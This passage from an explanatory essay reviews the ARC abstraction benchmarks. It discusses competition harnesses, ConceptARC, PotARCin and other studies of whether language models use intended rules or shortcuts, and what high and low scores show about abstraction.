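Tufa Labs had also won a prize in the middle of the year with an entry called The Duck. ARC Prize describes it as an open language model, Qwen3.6-27B, that played by writing and running Python code. The model could view the screen as a picture or as text and zoom in on parts of it. The Duck deleted old messages as it played, much as the official harness did, but the model could also store information about the game in Python variables. The team found that handmade tools made the model play worse, and credited its progress to images and better base models.

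Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place in the paper competition with the opposite approach to memory. Their method keeps a complete record of what the model has seen and done, and lets the model search it with code. Fox had helped build Duke University's harness, an early version of the same idea. It solved all three public games its developers had worked with but had mixed results on unfamiliar ones.

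## What abstraction is, and experiments that look behind the score

An ARC score does not show whether a solver used the intended rule or a shortcut like "keep the leftmost shape". Researchers have therefore asked models to explain their answers, use the same rule in other ways, and apply it to many more inputs. Interpreting the results requires a definition of abstraction that does not depend on the score.

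### Defining abstraction

Abstraction means forming a general concept or rule from particular cases and applying it to new cases that differ on the surface. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter studied it through analogies between strings of letters. Suppose abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change ijk in the same way. The rule "replace the last letter with d" fits the example and gives ijd. Most people prefer ijl, because they see the change as moving the last letter one step forward in the alphabet.

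In the 1980s, Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell developed a program called Copycat to model how people solve such puzzles. The string xyz is a harder case because no letter follows z. As *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) explains, abc starts the alphabet and xyz ends it, so the solver can reverse the rule and move the first letter back one step to get wyz. Hofstadter and Mitchell call this kind of change conceptual slippage. In their view, someone who has grasped a concept can adapt it when a new case doesn't quite fit.

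Chollet's static puzzles require less flexibility, because the test input follows the same rule as the demonstrations. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) distinguish applying one rule within a task from abstraction across tasks. One task might require recolouring the lines inside a container, and another deleting the dots between two lines. The rules are different, but both depend on the concept of being inside something.

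Abstraction also comes in degrees, and is greater when the cases have less in common. Chen and colleagues argue that ARC's static puzzles mostly use close analogies of colour, shape, position and number. Their own 200 puzzles show events such as ice melting or rings sliding down a column as changes on a grid. They report that undergraduates solved these puzzles reliably and that a range of language models did worse.

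On this definition, abstraction is different from getting the right answer, which the leftmost rule can do by luck, and from generalising to similar cases. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from a task where the solver had to identify the shape at the bottom of a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of its cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. A partly covered shape has missing cells, so its density tends to be low. The rule worked on the demonstrations and would have worked on all the task's test inputs, but it would fail if the shape on top were a thin outline.

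Abstraction is different from being able to state the rule. A solver can use a concept without having words for it, or state a rule and then misapply it.

### Four hard cases

A lookup table with every answer would never make a mistake, but it would contain no abstraction, because each entry is independent of the others. Such a table could not exist in practice, because there are too many possible grids. A real system that solves many new inputs chosen at random must therefore be using something more compact. This is evidence that it uses some general rule, but not evidence for any particular rule.

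A program that searches blindly for rules, like the winner of the 2020 competition, might find "keep the largest shape". That rule is as general as a person's and works on any grid. But the program's author supplied the concepts of shape and size. The program selects and combines abstractions that it did not form, and it cannot adapt them if no combination fits. The number of combinations it tries affects its efficiency, but not whether the resulting rule is abstract.

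**A person who solves a puzzle but cannot explain it** has the abstraction if they can still solve it when the colours, sizes and positions change. Infants can compare quantities long before they can talk about them, so being able to explain a concept is useful evidence of having it but is not required.

The "keep the leftmost" solver is the hardest case to judge, because its rule is as abstract as "keep the largest" but isn't the one the designer intended. The rule ignores colour, size and shape and applies to any grid, whereas a rule such as "erase colours 3 and 4" depends on details of the particular demonstrations. Experiments therefore have to test both whether a solver's rule is general and whether it is the rule people would use.

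| Solver | Correct answers | General rule | Intended rule | Can state it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lookup table | Always | No | No | No |
| Blind search | If its operations suffice | Yes, using its author's concepts | If the search finds it | Yes, as a program |
| Person who cannot explain | Yes | Yes, if changes of detail do not matter | Probably | No |
| "Keep the leftmost" | Sometimes | Yes | No | Possibly |

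### Groups of tasks that share a concept

One way to tell whether a solver understands a concept or just got lucky is to test the concept repeatedly in different settings. For *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) wrote ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "top and bottom" and "same and different", with three test inputs per task, or 480 in total. They kept the tasks easy for people because they thought the original ARC might be too hard to be useful for research. A solver that understands "inside" should do well on all ten tasks for that concept, while one that relies on an accidental feature should fail when that feature changes.

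People got 91% of the answers right. The winning program from an earlier ARC competition on the website Kaggle got 52%, and GPT-4 got 25%. People scored well above both programs on every concept.

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) examined two possible objections to GPT-4's result. The original prompt might have been too sparse, so the researchers added fuller instructions and a solved example. Reading grids as text might also have disadvantaged the model, so they gave the simplest tasks as images to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures. Beger and colleagues tested a later model, GPT-4o, without tools, and it solved 14.6% of ConceptARC as text and none of it as images.

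These scores are now out of date. OpenAI's o3 reached 77% on the same tasks in text form, slightly above people's first-attempt score in the same study.

### Asking models to state their rules

Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute then investigated how the models achieved the higher scores. The study, by Beger and colleagues, first appeared as *Do AI models perform human-like abstract reasoning across modalities?* It tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on all 480 ConceptARC test inputs. Each model had one attempt at each input and had to return a grid and a plain-English rule. The researchers ran the tasks as text and as images, with and without access to Python.

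For comparison, they used unpublished answers from the people in the 2023 study, who saw the tasks as pictures. Those participants also wrote down their rules, but the experimenters kept only the rules that came with correct grids.

Given text and no Python, o3 solved 77.1% of the inputs, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. People solved 73% on their first attempt. The 91% reported for people in 2023 probably includes later attempts. Given images and no Python, no model scored above 7%. Python raised o3's image score to 29.2%, probably because the model could use image-processing software, but it made little difference to the other two models' scores.

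The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule captured the concept that the designer had in mind. An unintended rule fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and a wrong rule did not fit them at all. This required judgement, but in a check on 192 rules, pairs of researchers agreed 84.8% of the time. The table shows the rules behind correct grids when the models had text and Python:

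| | Intended | Unintended | Wrong | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People (images) | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

More than a quarter of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 7% of people's. But the human figure is uncertain, because nearly a fifth of people's rules were missing or too vague to classify. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. This seems unlikely, but the gap could be smaller than it looks.

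Many unintended rules relied on the numbers that stand for colours. In one task, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the demonstrations but produced the wrong grid on the test input. In another task, o3 recoloured cells according to which colour had the higher number. These numbers are arbitrary labels, so a rule that depends on them would break if the designer swapped red for blue.

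Other unintended rules were long procedures with no obvious connection to the concept, or separate instructions for each demonstration. Models also tended to write about cells, rows and values, while people more often wrote about objects, lines and squares. When the overlapping-shape tasks were presented as text, 71% of the models' rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended.

This comparison puts models at a disadvantage, because they were given numbers while people saw colours. Someone looking at a picture wouldn't think to sort red and blue by number, but might if given the grid as digits. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested people this way. They reply that other researchers have treated high scores on the text version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that the models' unintended rules show why this inference is unsafe. This is a fair reply, but it only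 supports a claim about how humanlike the models' rules are. Some unintended rules, like "keep the leftmost", may still be quite general.

The researchers also found that models had stated an intended rule for many of the grids they got wrong. The table below compares how often each model produced a correct grid with how often it stated an intended rule, whether or not its grid was correct. All figures are for models with Python, and those for stated rules are calculated from the shares the study reports.

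| | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

With text inputs, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule, by 18 and 14 percentage points respectively. It did not overstate Claude's ability, because Claude stated the intended rule for many grids that it then got wrong. Some of Claude's grids were also marked wrong only because of their format.

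When tasks were presented as images, accuracy understated how often all three models found the intended rule. Gemini found the rule four times as often as it produced the correct grid. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object one cell out of place, and either mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Such visual errors affected 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's.

### Does a stated rule reveal the rule a model used?

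A model could produce a grid by one method and then write a plausible explanation unrelated to that method. Sorting the explanations would then show how models describe their answers, but not how they reach them.

Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule a model stated matched the grid it produced. The two matched in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it received text or images. This rules out explanations unconnected to the answer, but it cannot show which of several rules the model used. "Keep the largest" and "keep the leftmost" can give the same grid, so either statement would match.

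Wrong answers are more informative about whether a model used the rule it stated. Gemini sorted shapes by size and colour number, which led to an incorrect grid. It is hard to see why a model would invent such an odd rule afterwards to explain a mistake. A match between the rule and the grid is also stronger evidence when the rule is unusual, because few other rules would produce the same grid.

The objection also means that the study may have counted too few shortcuts. A model that used a shortcut might state the intended rule instead because it sounds more natural. People can misreport their own reasoning as well.

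Stated rules also vary from one attempt to the next. The researchers ran 48 of the test inputs three times. Each model's overall rates stayed about the same, but its rule fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the inputs. A single stated rule is therefore poor evidence of what a model will do with that task next time, even if it accurately describes what the model just did.

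A model's working notes avoid part of this problem if the model has to act on them later, as GPT-6 Astra did with its shorthand in the ARC-AGI-3 games. For the static puzzles, researchers have instead tested whether a model can use a rule consistently, which does not depend on its explanation being honest.

### Using one rule in five ways

*PotARCin*, which Claas Beger, Ryan Yi and Mitchell released in September 2026, tests whether a model that solves an ARC task can do other things with the same rule. The name refers to "Potemkin understanding", a term from earlier research for models that can define a concept but fail at simple uses of it. For the invented puzzle about the largest shape, the five tests would work like this:

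- **Definition:** write a program that keeps the largest shape in any suitable grid.
- **Classification:** look at five pairs of grids and say which ones follow the rule, with no mistakes.
- **Generation:** invent a new input and its correct output.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks the rule, for example by erasing a small shape left in the output.
- **Inversion:** given an output, draw an input that would lead to it.

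Computer programs mark all five tests, so nobody has to interpret an explanation. Definition demands more than Inversion, because a Definition program has to work on hundreds of examples and Inversion requires only one grid. In the largest-shape puzzle, a model could pass Inversion by copying the output, since a grid with only one shape stays the same under the rule. The researchers found that models often chose the simplest valid example.

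They tested five models on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, mostly at low reasoning settings:

| Model | Correct output grid | Passed all five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84–89% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84–89% | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% |

Scoring models on the five tests instead of on correct grids changes their ranking considerably. Claude produced correct grids far more often than Kimi, but the two did about equally well on the five tests. On 50 new handmade tasks, which no model could have trained on, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

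Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 44% of the time. To find out whether the variety of tests mattered, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks it had passed completely. At least one failure appeared in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, compared with 20.2% when a single kind of test was repeated five times. Variety therefore reveals some extra weaknesses, but most of these failures would also have appeared through repetition.

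The researchers also looked at tasks for which a model had written a correct program. On the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, about 79% of the model's wrong answers on three other tests contradicted its own program. They call this a Potemkin-like failure, in which a model can formalise a rule but does not apply it consistently.

The percentage is less striking than it sounds, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. It matters more that the model gave these wrong answers at all. But each test took place in a separate conversation, so the model could not see its program and had to work out the rule again from the demonstrations. It may have found the right rule in one conversation and a different rule in another. The wrong answers still show that the model was unreliable, but not that it ignored a rule it had just written down.

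The models were especially likely to mistake people's wrong answers for correct ones. On the new tasks, GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of these wrong answers and MiniMax accepted 71%. Such errors often come from a rule similar to the intended one, so recognising them requires knowing the intended rule precisely. But some of these answers may follow another rule that also fits the demonstrations, as the leftmost rule does.

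The study has no human scores for the five tests. The only check on its new tasks was a small one, with two or three members of the research team trying each task. Most people who can keep the largest shape could presumably also spot a pair that breaks the rule, but they might make mistakes over five pairs or struggle to write a program. The results show that a correct grid is poor evidence of a reliable and reusable rule, but they don't show how far the models are from people.

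### More test inputs, and evidence from inside the model

Most ARC tasks have only one test input, so a shortcut may well go unnoticed. Mondorf and colleagues built a program that generates tasks for the 16 ConceptARC concepts and used it to make 1,600 new tasks, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs. They tested models whose weights anyone can download, and the best, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.5% of the test inputs correctly. It solved at least one input in 93% of tasks, but all ten in only 23%.

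Qwen would have solved all ten inputs in about 1% of tasks if its mistakes had been spread at random, and in about 63% if it had always solved either all of a task's inputs or none. The actual result lies between these figures, so Qwen probably had a reliable rule for some tasks and a partial or badly executed one for many others. In 69% of the tasks, at least one model solved all ten inputs, so faulty puzzles cannot explain most of the failures.

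Qwen did best on tasks about the centre of a grid (83%) and worst on counting (33%), comparing objects (36%) and ordering them (40%). The researchers suggest that counting may have been hard partly because these tasks displayed the answer as coloured bars drawn over the input.

They also trained a small image-based network from scratch on the three examples in each task. It solved all ten inputs in only 2% of tasks. With 24 examples per task, it solved all ten in 58%, more than any of the language models did with three. Extra examples rule out more shortcuts, so the network's failures seem to come largely from having too few examples. The difference also shows how much harder it is to find the right rule from three examples, as ARC requires.

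Mondorf and colleagues then looked for abstractions inside Qwen without relying on its answers or explanations. Qwen processes text in layers, each of which turns its input into a long list of numbers. They recorded these numbers just after the model had read the demonstrations, and measured how often tasks with the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced more similar numbers than tasks with different operations. This would happen 50% of the time by chance.

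Tasks with the same operation were closer in 61.6% of comparisons in the first layer and 73.4% in a later one. The later figure hardly changed when the researchers compared only tasks that looked alike, whereas simple visual features of the grids gave about 60% under the same conditions. Grouping tasks by the 16 ConceptARC concepts gave a weaker result, 64.5%. Qwen thus seems to represent what happens to an object in a way that carries over between quite different puzzles. It seems to do this less for broader ideas, such as being inside something.

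This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a language model forms abstractions at all. But the evidence is a correlation, and the researchers have not shown that Qwen uses these patterns when it answers. To test that, they propose changing the numbers to resemble those for another operation and checking whether the answer changes to match.

### Failures that follow the grid instead of the rule

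A solver with the right abstraction can still fail because it misreads the grid. In that case, its mistakes should depend on the grid's size or presentation, even when the rule stays the same.

**Grid size.** *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) tested whether four model configurations could say which quarter of a grid contained an X, a task that requires almost no abstraction. All four did well on small grids. On the largest, up to 300 by 300 cells, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were right 20–30% of the time, about the same as guessing. The two versions of Claude 3.7 fell to around 60%. The models often misread the grid at the start and then chose a quarter that fit the misreading. These grids were much larger than ARC's, but the pattern is the same as in smaller ones.

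In experiments that changed only the size of the grids, Nishat and colleagues trained a version of Qwen with 1.7 billion parameters on grids no larger than 15 by 15. It solved 68.5% of new small puzzles but only 24.3% of large ones. When they trained it on large grids instead, it solved 65% of large puzzles and 51.4% of small ones, so it could evidently handle large grids after practising on them. Nishat and colleagues caution that these failures do not prove that a model lacks abstract reasoning, because the score alone cannot show what happened inside it.

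**Encoding.** In a small additional experiment, Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with a different symbol for each digit, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. The puzzles were otherwise identical. Each figure is for a single attempt per task:

| | Digits, first run | Digits, second run | Symbols, first run | Symbols, second run |
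|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% | 80.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% | 23.5% | 16.8% | 13.5% |

The researchers conclude that GPT-5.2 had adapted to the usual digits by training on ARC tasks. This fits the colour code that appeared in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. But unfamiliar punctuation may also be harder for a model to read and copy accurately, so some of the drop may not come from ARC training. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its score, so most of its success did not depend on the digits.

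Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate perception from reasoning in three sets of visual puzzles similar to ARC. A model first described each picture without seeing the others, so the description could not reveal the rule. The solver then received the descriptions together with the pictures. On Mini-ARC, which has smaller grids, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8.1% to 20.1%.

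The effect was largest on ACRE, a puzzle set in which the solver must work out which objects activate a board. LLaVA-1.5, a weak model by current standards, scored 34.5% using its own descriptions and 82.5% using GPT-4o's. GPT-4o alone scored 93%. Most of the difference between the two models on this test therefore seems to come from how well they describe pictures.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of failures to perception. This figure probably overstates the importance of perception, because they classified each failure by its earliest mistake. If a model misread a picture and would also have missed the rule, they counted only the failure of perception. On Mini-ARC, GPT-4o still failed four-fifths of the tasks even when given the descriptions. In many ARC tasks, deciding which cells belong together as an object is also part of finding the rule,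 so the line between perception and abstraction is not always clear.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) compared text and image input in ls20, an ARC-AGI-3 game. On the first level, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed after 200 to 300 moves when given the screen as numbers, but finished in 12 to 24 moves when given a picture of the same screen. When it also had a written description of the layout and could run code, it needed six. Banwait concludes that perception, not planning, determines success in the games. One trial on one level is far too little evidence for such a general claim, but the difference is large enough to justify a proper test.

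This result seems to contradict the study by Mitchell's group, in which models did much worse with images. The two studies used different models, but the tasks also differed. A static puzzle requires every cell to be copied exactly, so even a slight misreading makes the answer wrong. A player going through a maze mainly needs to see where the walls are. Models may understand a layout better from an image, even if they reproduce it more accurately from text.

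### Which models the studies tested

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* | GPT-4, GPT-4V |
| Beger and colleagues | Mainly o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4; GPT-5.2 for the symbol test |
| *Stuck in the Matrix* | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, LLaVA-1.5 |
| Nishat and colleagues | Three small models that they trained on ARC-like tasks |
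| *PotARCin* | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 |
| Banwait | Gemini 3.1 Pro for the comparison of text and images |
| Mondorf and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS-120B and other models with downloadable weights |

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Fable 5.2, which scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 in the autumn of 2026. *PotARCin* came closest, because it tested Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1. A model could therefore score high on ARC-AGI-1 and still use the rules of its tasks inconsistently.

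That finding may not hold for the later models. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but a model that completes nearly every game has to apply what it learns over many moves and several levels. The rates of unintended rules that Mitchell's group measured in o3 are older still. Repeating the work on newer models should be fairly easy, because the code for *PotARCin* is public and its programs can generate new examples of each rule.

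## Does solving the test show abstraction?

The experiments that look behind the score tested older models. For the models that have since solved ARC-AGI-3, the main evidence of abstraction is the score itself. An argument from the score to abstraction needs four premises:

1. The hidden tasks are new to the model.
2. The only way to solve a new task of this kind is to form its general rule.
3. The model forms the rule, and not the harness, a search program around the model or the people who built it.
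4. The ability carries over to other domains.

A model could form abstractions during the test without being able to form them elsewhere, so the last premise matters only for the claim that the model is good at abstraction in general.

### Are the hidden tasks new?

The answer to a hidden task is new to a model unless the task has leaked, but the concepts usually are not. According to *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, every concept needed for ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks also appears in its training tasks. Vakde considers this a strength of the test, because a solver can learn the concepts it needs from a small set of tasks. But it also means that a task is new mostly in how it combines familiar concepts.

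A developer with enough synthetic tasks can cover many of these combinations. If the puzzles draw on 50 concepts, there are 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible sets of three, so a million practice tasks spread evenly over them would include each combination about 48 times. There are more than two million sets of five, and the order of the steps also matters, so long chains are much harder to cover. Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps, and a model may well have practised something very close to them. ARC-AGI-2 tasks leave the model more to work out, although the foundation believes dense practice has affected both versions.

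Practice does not remove all the novelty. A model still has to recognise from about three examples which combination of operations a task uses. People have also met symmetry and counting before they take the test. But abstraction means forming a rule, and a model that has practised "keep the largest shape and flip it" 48 times may only be recognising one it already has.

The premise is better supported for the games, because the designers made the hidden ones unlike the public ones. OpenAI also points to a demonstration outside the test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. This is only modest evidence, because a sequel has a lot in common with the original game. GPT-6 Astra appeared more than five months after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what it was trained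 on.

### Does a correct answer require the general rule?

This premise is not literally true for the static puzzles, because a shortcut can produce the right grid. A weaker and more plausible version is that a solver getting nearly every task right must be using good general rules for most of them.

A high score on ARC-AGI-2 rules out heavy reliance on shortcuts only if those shortcuts often fail. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, so the model fails 4.2% of the tasks. If shortcuts gave the right grid half the time, the model could be using them on at most roughly 8.4% of tasks, since more would cause too many failures. If they worked 90% of the time, it could be using them on up to roughly 42% of tasks.

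Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, raise a different objection, to the kind of problem ARC sets. Both work at Lab42, a research institute that ran two earlier ARC competitions. They argue that combinations of a few basic operations can express every ARC rule, and that a solver can check any combination against the demonstration pairs before it submits an answer. A solver with enough computing power can therefore keep trying combinations until one fits. In their view, this is how o3 reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

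They think that such a solver skips the hardest part of most problems, which is finding a useful way to represent them. A traveller looking for the best route has to decide what matters, such as time and money, before comparing the options. In an ARC task this step is already done, because the solver knows it is looking for a rule made of grid operations. Outside the test, people also often cannot check an answer before acting on it. For example, pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink. A robot could rehearse in a simulation, but only if its makers already understood the coffee machine well enough to simulate it.

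Pfister and Jud relied on Chollet's suggestion at the time that o3 was searching through a huge number of programs, but the token counts make blind search unlikely. The cheaper o3 run used about 330,000 tokens per task across six attempts. Even if o3 could state and check a rule in 100 tokens, which is too few to write out a 10 by 10 grid, it could have tried only 3,300 rules per task. That is a third of the two-step combinations of 100 basic operations and a tiny share of the longer ones, yet o3 solved 75.7% of the tasks. It must have tried promising rules early, and picking out promising rules from a few examples is a large part of abstraction.

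Pfister and Jud could reply that o3 owed its good guesses to training. They define an agent as more intelligent the less knowledge it needs to achieve its goals, so they would treat success built on learned operations as skill rather than intelligence. This is a reasonable objection to calling o3 intelligent, but a weaker objection to saying that it abstracts, because a rule found by trial and error can still be general. Pfister and Jud also allow that language models seem to have some capacity for abstraction, though an unreliable one.

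The ARC-AGI-3 games avoid much of this criticism. Pfister and Jud proposed their own benchmark, in which a system would enter ten unknown worlds, once each. It might have to build housing on a simulated Mars, or produce a chemical element on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe. ARC-AGI-3 is far more modest, but the player also enters an unknown world, has to find out what matters there, and loses marks for wasted moves. A model can still privately test many theories against what it has already seen, but trying huge numbers of moves would not work. Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

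A player with a wrong theory can get through a level, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the game ka59, but is unlikely to get through a whole game. If a wrong theory had an independent 30% chance of working on each level, the player would finish all six levels in fewer than one game in a thousand. The real odds are higher, because a theory that works on one level is more likely to work on the next. But the designers make later levels combine what the player learned earlier, so a theory that is only partly right tends to fail. Completing nearly every hidden game efficiently is therefore good evidence that Astra formed rules that held from level to level.

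### Does the model form the rule?

For the static puzzles, the answer depends on the system. Ryan Greenblatt's software made GPT-4o write and test thousands of programs, which it would not have done by itself. Poetiq's loop likewise gave its models a procedure to follow. In The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, an observer objects that Poetiq's method is specific to ARC and may not work on real problems. Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was designed for general use. Even if that is right, Poetiq's results are partly due to its software and not to the language model.

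Commercial models later passed Poetiq's score with no outside loop, but testers cannot see everything that happens inside a company's service. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model could be using its own tools behind the API, so a score listed under a model's name could include the work of other software. The paper also predicts that companies will adopt the best ideas from outside harnesses. This happened with chain-of-thought prompting, which outside researchers first used to get better answers from existing models and OpenAI later built into o1.

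Anyone can run the open model Qwen3.8-27B and see that it solves many ARC-AGI-2 tasks without a separate search program. This is good evidence that a language model can find the rules behind many of these tasks by itself. Outsiders cannot confirm the same for the commercial models that score above 90%.

Schema, the harness by Zeng and colleagues, gives the model a procedure to follow, but the model must still discover each game's rules. The Provider Adapter supplies only memory, so Astra's 99.9% is much better evidence about the model than Schema's 99%.

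Some of the credit could also go to the people who collected the training data and built automatic answer checkers. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models "remain bottlenecked by human intelligence" in this way. But a child who learns about symmetry at school and later sees it in an unfamiliar pattern has still recognised it herself. Where a system got a concept matters for judging how efficiently it learned, which is what Chollet wants to measure, but matters less for judging whether it recognised a general rule in a particular case.

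### Does the ability carry over?

In 2019, Chollet suggested that a machine with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He pointed out that people's scores on intelligence tests predict how well they do at many other things, and that such a machine would share people's basic concepts. But test scores need not predict other abilities in machines, as narrow solvers such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model show.

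A simple check is whether success on one version of ARC carries over to the next. The table below combines ARC Prize's results on ARC-AGI-2 with scores on the games under the Standard harness.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% |
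| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% |

The six models score within about five percentage points of each other on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, but their scores on the games range from 8% to 81%. ARC-AGI-2 is too easy to separate these models well, and the games also test memory. Still, the two versions have the same designers and require the same basic knowledge. If performance on one predicts performance on the other so poorly, a high score on the static puzzles is weak evidence of ability in law or medicine.

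In the spring of 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* concluded that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, is tied to knowledge of the domain. Its reason was that reasoning models need both relevant knowledge and an exact way to check answers.

The contrast with people seems too sharp. In the Wason selection task, most people fail to pick the cards they must turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers. They do much better when the rule is about under-age drinking, even though its logical form is the same. Human reasoning therefore also depends on what the problem is about, although people may depend on familiar material less than models do.

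Mathematics now provides evidence from outside the games. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team links ARC-AGI-3 to OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The team thinks the proofs and the games draw on the same abilities, including planning, memory and exploration.

These proofs show that language models can do original work on problems much harder than any ARC game. But mathematics has a vast literature to train on, and software can check a proof exactly, so it is the kind of domain in which *ARC-AGI-3* predicted models would do well. So we can't tell from the proofs whether one general ability produced both achievements or whether developers trained models well in two areas. A more informative test would use a subject with little written about it and no automatic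 checker.

### What low scores can and cannot show

For years, people also argued that failing ARC showed a lack of abstraction. This inference assumes that the model could read the task, remember what it had worked out and write its answer in the right form.

The early results on ARC-AGI-3 show how inferring ability from scores can go wrong. Every leading model scored below 1%, which the makers took as a sign of how far AI was from human-like adaptability, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April 2026, ARC Prize published its data on human players, commenting, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." In May, the foundation attributed the failures of two newer models to three kinds of reasoning error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, OpenAI showed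 that the harness had been deleting the model's reasoning. In one public game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six when it could keep its reasoning and a summary of earlier play.

*ARC-AGI-3* considers whether the test setup was to blame. Duke University's harness had greatly raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game, so the paper argues that the model must be able to read the screens and use the API. This is a fair conclusion, but the harness also let the model search a record of its earlier moves, which suggests that poor memory might be the problem. The paper describes managing this record as a central challenge, yet its conclusion attributes the gap to weaknesses in reasoning, exploration and planning.

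OpenAI grew suspicious of the low score because Sol had succeeded elsewhere, such as in solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. When a low score conflicts this strongly with other results, researchers should check the test before drawing conclusions about the model.

Later models did far better under the Standard harness, though, so the harness was not the only problem. The models tested in the spring must have lacked something that later ones have, even if only the skill of taking useful notes.

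How much a low score proves also depends on the claim being tested. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. One fair test that people pass and a model fails is enough to refute the claim that the model meets this definition. But failing some tasks cannot show that a model has no capacity for abstraction. Opus 4.7 scored zero on cd82 even though it had worked out what two of the controls did, which is a small abstraction.

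### What researchers have concluded

Chollet is a prominent critic of language models. In a 2024 interview, he said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing so much of the field towards language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) republished the remark a month after Astra solved ARC-AGI-3, but by then Chollet had been more positive about reasoning models for almost two years.

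In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet wrote that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, he added that passing the test did not amount to AGI. He took o3's failures on some very easy tasks as a sign that it differed fundamentally from human intelligence, and predicted that it might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2. The released o3 scored about 3%. He also expected a smart person to score above 95% without training, but typical testers scored far lower.

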